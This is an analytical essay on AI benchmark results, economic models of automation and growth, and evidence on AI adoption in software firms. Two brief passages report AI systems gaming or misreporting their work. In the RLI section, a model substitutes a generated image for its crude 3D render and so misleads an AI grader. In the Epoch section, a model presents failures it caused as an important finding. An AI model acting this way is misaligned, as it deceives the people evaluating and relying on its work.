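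Moravec's paradox should hold AI back most in robotics. Anthropic tested its models on RoboDojo, which simulates a robot with two arms, and reports scores of 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 64.9% for Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* says that Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, even though it wasn't explicitly trained for some of the tasks. This transfer is impressive, but a simulation leaves out worn parts, slippery objects and the cost of breaking something.

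### Tests on realistic work

Ordinary benchmarks leave out many of these difficulties, so researchers have built tests from work that people do for money. The most demanding is probably the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

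| AI system | Projects completed to a professional standard | Who published the score |
|---|---|---|
| Best system at the test's release | 2.5% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in roughly a year, about a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. Another 27-fold increase in the odds would take the rate to 95%. Better models account for only part of this progress. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the later tests also used better software around the model, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work.

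Grading also makes a large difference. The center's AI judge matched human evaluators on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering its crude 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the substitution. Anthropic's table doesn't list the graders for the 41.3% score, so that score deserves less confidence than the center's own.

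The RLI projects also raise doubts about extrapolating time horizons beyond programming. Success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer, and if anything were slightly higher. AI finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet it couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

These figures also allow a rough check on Erdil's argument about cost. The center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other new models. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950 at a 15.8% success rate ($150/0.158) and $363 at a 41.3% rate, compared with an average human price of $633. Neither Fable 5 figure includes paying somebody to find the acceptable results.

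Models score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, than on RLI. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that graders rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a human professional's in about 71% of comparisons, while the same model scored 2.5% on RLI. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with clearer instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI has since built a harder internal version with longer projects, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that even high scores wouldn't imply the automation of whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

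OSWorld tests whether AI can operate ordinary computer programs. In September 2026, Journal du Net listed GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at about 73% on OSWorld 2. In November, Anthropic reported 83.5% for Fable 5.1 and 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on a different version, an offline set that it labels "partial". Fable 5.1's score rose about 10 points with the change of version and scoring, more than the roughly 6 points separating it from Fable 5.2.

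In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI five kinds of task that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and every result would have needed revision or a fresh start. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test with newer models, and none met the standard for employees.

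A score of 65% can be of little use when work must meet every requirement. If a report has ten requirements and AI has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about 60% of the time. For the same reason, AI's usefulness can rise suddenly once it can meet most of the requirements. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

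### Long projects that succeeded

AI has nevertheless completed some very large projects. Anthropic says that one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a prototype that starts on a laptop, with storage, windows and a login screen. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes two more of the company's examples. In one, the model helped rewrite a software service in another programming language, and the new version started about 26 times faster. In the other, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to convert a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

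These examples suggest that small errors don't always ruin long tasks, but all of the projects allowed frequent, easy checks. An operating system starts or crashes, engineers can compare a rewritten service with the original, and a proof checker rejects invalid steps. The AI could therefore retry each part until it worked. Anthropic also chose which projects to publicise, so we can't tell from these examples how often such projects fail.

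In everyday use at the start of the year, only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes, according to an Anthropic analysis quoted by Ftrain. Anthropic warns against comparing this figure directly with METR's time horizons, partly because Claude Code often stops to ask the user something.

### Which obstacles are shrinking

AI's current weaknesses are a poor guide to its weaknesses over the next decade. Erdil points out that a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, didn't mention programming, mathematics or reading comprehension. Recent changes are a better guide to the next year or two. The table below compares two Anthropic models released about ten weeks apart, using the company's own figures.

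| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Cut in the shortfall from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (simulated robot) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 52% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 35% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 31% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 29% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 29% |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work, graded on a list of requirements) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 12% |

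If the shortfall shrank by 30% every ten weeks, it would fall to a tenth of its size in about 15 months, close to the 13 months that Ord's formula gives for each added nine of reliability. If it shrank by 12% every ten weeks, the same drop would take about three and a half years. One pair of models is a weak basis for a trend, and flawed questions keep scores on many tests from ever reaching 99%.

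Workers' ratings also suggest broad progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Their study covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it can't show how quickly AI is getting better at remembering a job's unwritten rules from month to month. The tests in the table don't measure that either.

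## How tasks that stay hard to automate limit total output

Even if AI became reliable and cheap enough to do most of the work in the economy, many economists expect that total output would rise much less than AI's abilities suggest. They reason that production would still need the work that AI can't do. Kwa's model applied this reasoning to AI research through Amdahl's law. Economists use a more general version, in which output depends on how well plentiful tasks can make up for scarce ones.

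### A worked example

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.5 and one group of tasks becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use only about 5% more of it relative to the rest. A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution turns the amounts of two groups of tasks, *X* and *Z*, into total output *Y*:

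*Y* = (*a* × *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *Z*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *X* is the group that AI improves, *Z* is everything else, and *a* is the weight on *X*. If *X* and *Z* both start at 1, output starts at 1 too, and *a* is the share of spending that goes to *X*. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

*Y* = 1 / (*a*/*X* + (1 − *a*)/*Z*)

For example, if the automated tasks have a weight of 80%, AI makes them ten times as productive, and nothing else changes, output is 1/(0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6 times its old level. If AI makes them infinitely productive, the first term disappears and output is 1/0.2, or 5 times its old level.

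When σ is 1, the function becomes *Y* = *X*^0.8 × *Z*^0.2. Raising productivity on the automated tasks tenfold multiplies output by 6.3, and raising it a thousandfold multiplies output by 251. Output has no upper limit in this case. An elasticity below 1 limits output because every task is then essential.

These results assume that everyone stays at their old task. But if machines take over 80% of the tasks completely, the people who did them can move to the other 20%. If workers were spread evenly to begin with, each remaining task now has five times as many people. Output is then 5 × 5 = 25 times its old level instead of 5 times. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the general formula for this effect, in which β is the share of tasks that machines have taken over:

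gain = (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ))

| Elasticity | Tenfold productivity, workers stay | Unlimited productivity, workers stay | Tenfold productivity, workers move | Unlimited productivity, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 1 | 6.3 | No limit | 6.3 | No limit |

With unlimited productivity, letting workers move multiplies output by 5, while raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies it by 2.5. The 25-fold gain is optimistic because it assumes that a former accountant is as good at nursing or plumbing as people already in those jobs, and that the extra workers don't need more equipment.

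### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why services such as live music keep getting more expensive. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has grown. As manufactured goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to work whose productivity has barely grown. This is Baumol's cost disease, and it slows the growth of the whole economy.

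In the worked example with σ at 0.5, a tenfold rise in the automated tasks' productivity cuts their share of spending from 80% to 29% (0.08/0.28). The first doubling of their productivity raises output by 67%, but doubling it from tenfold to twentyfold raises output by only 17%. AI can therefore keep improving at the same pace while its contribution to growth shrinks.

Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Prices fell faster than use rose, as they would with an elasticity below 1. This is useful evidence about computers that made existing tasks cheaper, but weaker evidence about AI, because taking over new tasks raises the share of income paid to machines, and AI might do that much faster than earlier software did.

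### Weak links and simulated growth

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to study AI and growth. In their model, automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which makes labour more productive, but it also spreads machines over more tasks. They concluded that bottlenecks, the inputs or tasks that limit total output, may hold growth back. Growth can still explode if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

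In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold production back "weak links". He notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He and Tonetti calculated how much richer the United States would be if part of its economy became infinitely productive and everything else stayed the same. If that part makes up a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies their formula to two cases they consider.

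| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | One third | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones later considered AI that replaces half of all economic inputs and still found that output would rise by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The same formula gives this result with an elasticity of 0.2, but output would double with an elasticity of 0.5.

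The table also leaves out what the replaced office workers would do next. Suppose that office work, other labour and capital each receive a third of income, and that the office workers all move into the other jobs and do them as well as the people already in them. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain from automating cognitive labour then rises from 19% to about 48%.

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how automation has worked in the past. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, automation at that rate would by itself raise labour productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year, close to the 2.3% that Jones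 and Tonetti calculate from official data. They also estimate that growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would have been at least 87% lower if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task.

They then ran the model forward in two versions.

| | AI continues the historical pattern | All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry |
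|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people at a given task | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the historical version, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% of them to people forever. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI companies' expectations to this kind of bottleneck.

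The historical version is not a forecast of slow growth for ever. In the middle case, where the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth eventually approaches 19% a year. It gets there very slowly because the model is close to the boundary between steady and explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback from automation to growth by a number Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1:

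Φ ≈ (*h* + *x*/(1 − σ)) / *g*

Here *h* is how fast people get better at their tasks (0.5% a year), *x* is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is initial growth (3%). With σ at 0.3, Φ is just under 1 if *x* is 1.7%, the historical version, and about 2 if *x* is 4%, as in the computer industry. Raising σ to 0.5 in the historical version gives a Φ of 1.3, which is also explosive. So in this middle case, a modest change in the elasticity determines whether growth eventually explodes, although the explosion could still take a long time.

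The estimates of past automation are also sensitive to assumptions. When Jones and Tonetti halved the automation rate that ChatGPT had given them, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They call their paper preliminary, and in slides from May 2026, about a month after that draft, Jones showed growth in the fast version of the simulations reaching 13% instead of almost 10%.

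### Jobs whose steps multiply

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production, the value of a product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the rest. Kremer named the model after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks in a job. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a job has four tasks and a 40-hour week, and the quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it. The table ignores wages and the cost of the AI.

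| Tasks AI already does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Value of the output, if AI matches the worker's original quality | Quality AI needs before it is worth giving it one more task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 42% of the worker's original quality |
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 59% |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 400% |

AI that is less than half as good as the worker is already worth using for the first task, because it frees time for the others. If quality rose in proportion to hours, AI would have to be four times as good as the worker originally was to take over the last task, because the worker now spends the whole week on it. Quality doesn't keep rising that fast, so the real threshold is lower, but it would usually still rise as the worker concentrated on fewer tasks.

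Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Measures that count how many of a job's tasks AI can do will therefore overstate how many people lose their jobs. They also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together to benefit, so adoption can come in jumps even when AI improves smoothly.

Jones gives radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Uber drivers are in a worse position, since a self-driving car takes over almost everything they are paid to do.

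### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's effect over the next ten years directly from the tasks it can do. His method uses Hulten's theorem, which says that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those where it pays × labour's share of costs × saving per task

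The working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will add at most 0.66% to total factor productivity in total over ten years. Acemoglu's inputs are that roughly 20% of tasks are within AI's reach, 23% of those will be worth automating within the decade, and the average saving on labour costs is 27%. If labour makes up about 53% of costs, the gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.53 × 0.27, or 0.66%.

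Only about 4.6% of tasks change in this calculation, and the result is very sensitive to each of the four fractions it multiplies. If AI could do 60% of tasks, paid for itself on half of those and saved 40%, the gain would be 6.4%. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

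*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but omits the most important ones, above all faster research. It argues that productivity growth could double merely because more scientific fields start to rely on computing power. This is a fair criticism of using 0.66% as a forecast of AI's total effect. The estimate is more useful as a calculation of what 2023-level assistants would add if they only made existing tasks cheaper. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it can't describe an economy in which AI does most of the work.

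### Which tasks are likely to remain

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades. Their examples include caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, closing a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

Rewiring a renovated building is hard for a robot because every building is different and mistakes are dangerous. Better robots could remove this obstacle. For regulated decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or prescribing a controlled drug, the obstacle is the law. AI may do the analysis long before the law allows it to make the decision, and until then the work has to wait for a person to approve it. Parliaments could change such rules in a year or keep them for a century, so AI's technical progress is a poor guide to how long they will last.

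Other work may remain because customers want a person to do it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still mostly watch other people play. Parents may also prefer human kindergarten teachers.

Experiments can also take time that thinking can't shorten. AI can choose better drugs and run more trials at once, but a trial that has to show that a drug prevents heart attacks over five years still takes five years. Land and minerals limit output in much the same way, though they aren't tasks.

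Not all tasks that stay hard to automate would hold back the rest of the economy. A shortage of electricians delays factories and data centres, but a shortage of footballers doesn't. The production function doesn't capture this difference because it uses the same elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks.

Tasks that stay hard to automate can hold down measured growth even when factories don't depend on them. Suppose that goods become so cheap that people spend only 10% of their income on them and 90% on services performed by people. If the output of goods grows by 50% a year and the output of services by 1%, statisticians would report total growth of about 5.9%, because they weight growth by spending. A forecast that output will grow by 30% a year could then fail despite the rapid growth in factory output.

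### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does today. Their case starts from the premise that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. If the number of workers and machines doubles, output doubles even without new ideas, and the larger economy also produces more ideas. For much of history, more people meant more ideas, which helped feed more people. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy that needs more AI workers can build them.

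Suppose that each doubling of machines and AI workers leads to ideas that make them 20% more productive. If growth starts at 10% a year, the first doubling takes 7 years and the next about 6. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the equations output becomes infinite after 42 years. Energy or materials would run out first, but growth could become very fast before then.

The AI workforce could also grow much faster than a human one. Erdil estimated that Nvidia's chips had the computing power of about four million human brains. If that power doubled every year, it would pass four billion brains in ten years, roughly one for each of today's human workers.

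Bottlenecks alone don't rule out a decade of explosive growth, because even a limited gain in output can produce it if automation happens quickly. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its final extent. In the worked example, unlimited productivity on 80% of tasks raised output at most 5-fold if workers stayed on their current tasks and 25-fold if they moved to the remaining 20%. Those gains mean growth of 17% or 38% a year if spread over ten years, and 6% or 11% a year if spread over thirty.

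If machines can do every task, including building more machines, output no longer depends on the number of people. In the simplest model, output is *B* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *B* is the value that a dollar's worth of them produces in a year. If people invest a share *i* of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, then:

growth = *i* × *B* − δ

Jones and Tonetti's simulations use an investment rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and initial capital that produces 40% of its value each year. At those rates, full automation gives growth of only 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%. If a $50,000 robot can do $50,000 worth of work a year, *B*, the yearly output per dollar of capital, is 1 and growth is 15%. Reaching 30% would take a robot that pays for itself in about seven months, or a much higher investment rate. Full automation leads to explosive growth only if machines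 are or become cheap relative to what they produce. Better machines raise *B*, and AI that does research could improve them quickly.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Its author expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and thinks energy and other physical inputs, rather than labour, will then limit growth. He argues that the elasticity of substitution (σ) will then stop mattering, but it would still determine how badly a shortage of energy or copper limits everything else. He is right that output could then grow much faster than human skills do. He thinks robots mainly need more training data, computing power and ordinary hardware engineering, which is a bold claim when the best published scores still come from simulated robots.

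Economists often reply that earlier technologies didn't raise America's growth rate. As Conversable Economist recounts, income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the car and a roughly 100-million-fold improvement in computing. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from falling. The record is a good reason to doubt that one more useful technology will change the trend. But growth did speed up during the Industrial Revolution, before this record starts, and none of the inventions since then could do nearly every kind of work.

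Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth from AI, including regulation and bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it. Erdil expects such AI to take decades, so someone can believe in explosive growth without expecting it soon.

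### What divides the two sides

Both sides can use the same equations. They disagree mainly about the numbers in the table.

| Quantity | What favours slow growth | What favours explosive growth | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Well below 1 | Close to 1 or above | Estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for capital and labour |
| Share of tasks that always need people | Above zero | Zero | ChatGPT's estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023 |
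| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | About 2% | 4% or more | ChatGPT's estimates of 1.7% for private business and 4.2% for computers |
| Extra ideas from 1% more research | Well under 1% | Close to 1% or more | About 0.3% in the long run, the value Jones and Tonetti take from earlier research |
| Yearly value of a robot's work, relative to its price | Under 1 | Well over 1 | Very little for general-purpose robots |

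The elasticity of substitution between tasks has the most evidence, but that evidence is indirect. Published estimates measure how easily firms substitute between capital and labour, which includes giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. That is reasonable for the past, but firms that redesign their products and methods around AI might find ways to do without tasks that now seem essential.

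The evidence on the share of tasks that will always need people is much weaker. We can't determine that share from past automation, because the paths with and without full automation stay close together for 75 years in Jones and Tonetti's historical simulations. Tests of robots on varied physical work would be more informative than another few decades of growth statistics.

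## How long organisations take to turn AI into output

Tasks that AI can't do limit how much the economy gains from it, and firms also need time to adopt AI for the tasks it can do. An insurance company that wants AI to settle claims has to choose a supplier, make sure customers' data will be safe, connect the system to its old records and decide who is liable when the AI wrongly refuses a claim. The company also needs people to check the decisions, at least until it knows which claims the AI gets wrong.

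Reorganising the work is often the slowest part of turning AI into output. Suppose that five people maintain a program, and each change takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. Four people write, one reviews, and the team finishes four changes a day. If AI halves the writing time, the writers produce eight changes a day, but the reviewer can still check only four, so output doesn't rise until the team reorganises. If everyone both writes and reviews, each change takes six hours in total, and the team's 40 hours a day are enough for about 6.7 changes, a gain of 67%.

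### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

The best-known example of such a delay is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They passed half only in the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity also began to grow much faster.

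In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But these gains required new factories, so many owners waited until their old ones wore out.

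*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a technology such as AI can seem to lower productivity before raising it. Firms spend money and staff time on new processes and training, but national accounts mostly don't count the results as investment. Suppose a firm produces 100 units a year and then assigns a tenth of its staff to reorganising the work. Output falls to 90 with the same number of staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm is building something valuable. When everyone returns to production, the new methods raise output to 115. Measured productivity then rises by 28%, although the real improvement over the old methods is 15%.

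The three economists estimated that counting these hidden investments in computers and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that AI isn't working, but they aren't evidence that it is, since a useless tool would produce the same figures. An economist could tell the difference only by finding the hidden investment, for instance in the hours staff spend redesigning their work.

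### The case that adoption sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four steps they describe: researchers invent a method, developers build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations change their structures, rules and habits to suit them. Each step depends on the ones before it, and experience from real use feeds back into research. A sudden advance in a laboratory would therefore speed up only the beginning of the process.

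Their evidence is strongest for work in which mistakes are dangerous. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* notes their finding that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools. A hospital or a court can't easily try out a new method widely to see what goes wrong.

Radiology is a less convincing example of delayed adoption. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when Hinton said to stop training them. The clinic adopted AI quickly, so this is an example of a bottleneck instead.

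### Following the gain through software

Software offers the best evidence on where AI's gains are lost, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly every step of their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each of 246 real tasks to allow or forbid the use of AI.

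The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This shows that people can willingly use a tool that slows them down and not notice. It doesn't show that AI slowed developers in general, because these were large, mature projects with strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used the trial's main AI tool before.

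METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the original group and 4% for the new one, but both confidence intervals included a 9% increase. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The true gain was probably larger than the experiment found, by an unknown amount.

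Surveys don't settle the question. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), participants typically thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

#### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

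Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The increase took ten months and came mostly after developers had used AI for a while. In the main estimate, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and continued use brought the total gain to 46%. The larger raw increase also includes the effects of company-wide changes.

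The 46% gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. However, He and colleagues found little sign that developers were gaming the target. The typical pull request got larger, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

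Reviewing became the bottleneck as the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewed 84% by the end, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but faults that make code harder to maintain can take years to show.

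The age of the code mattered too. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. A firm with mostly old systems may therefore have to replace some of them before it benefits much, as factory owners did.

#### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures what happens after code is written, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common. The table adds up the paper's estimates for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

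| Stage | Increase | Where the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,630% | AI often writes longer code than the task needs |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% | People still have to turn code into meaningful changes |
| Pull requests | 150% | Little is lost here, because some agents open pull requests themselves |
| Projects worked on | 50% | Much of the extra work goes into existing projects |
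| Releases | 30% | People still review, test and prepare new versions |
| Use of new apps in their first three months | None | Users don't find the apps, or don't want them |

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases aren't quite comparable, because the figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits rise by about 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases. Counting releases may also understate the gain, since each release counts as one however many improvements it contains.

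The last row comes from app stores. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and downloads on Google's store also stayed flat. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or people have no more time than before to look for apps. They also have no data on software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

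One study estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work at the next stage, which is low even compared with the values economists use for the whole economy. But the estimate is based on developers who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, observed no more than 30 weeks after adoption. It reflects how teams cope before they have had time to reorganise, so it is a poor guide to the limit on output ten years later.

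#### Did organisations learn, or did the models improve?

Both groups found that gains from newer tools grew over time, but they explain this differently. He et al. emphasise accumulated use and compare the pattern to the long delay before computers raised productivity. Demirer et al. attribute more of the growth to better models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain fell and then levelled off under two earlier versions of Anthropic's Opus model, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out.

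If better models caused the increase, organisations were quick to benefit, and part of the apparent deployment lag was time spent waiting for AI that worked well enough. If practice caused it, each new group of users will need months to catch up. The company's data can't separate the two explanations, because its use of AI rose steeply in the same months as the new models arrived. When He and colleagues tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

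### How many firms use AI

Outside software, adoption has been slower. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the change in wording, so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates the growth in adoption. Figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show that the share answering yes to the new question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The survey counts a café and a bank equally, and a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user.

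Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This could be the low part of a J-curve, or competition could be leading firms to pass the savings on to customers, in which case output could rise without any effect on profit.

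### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

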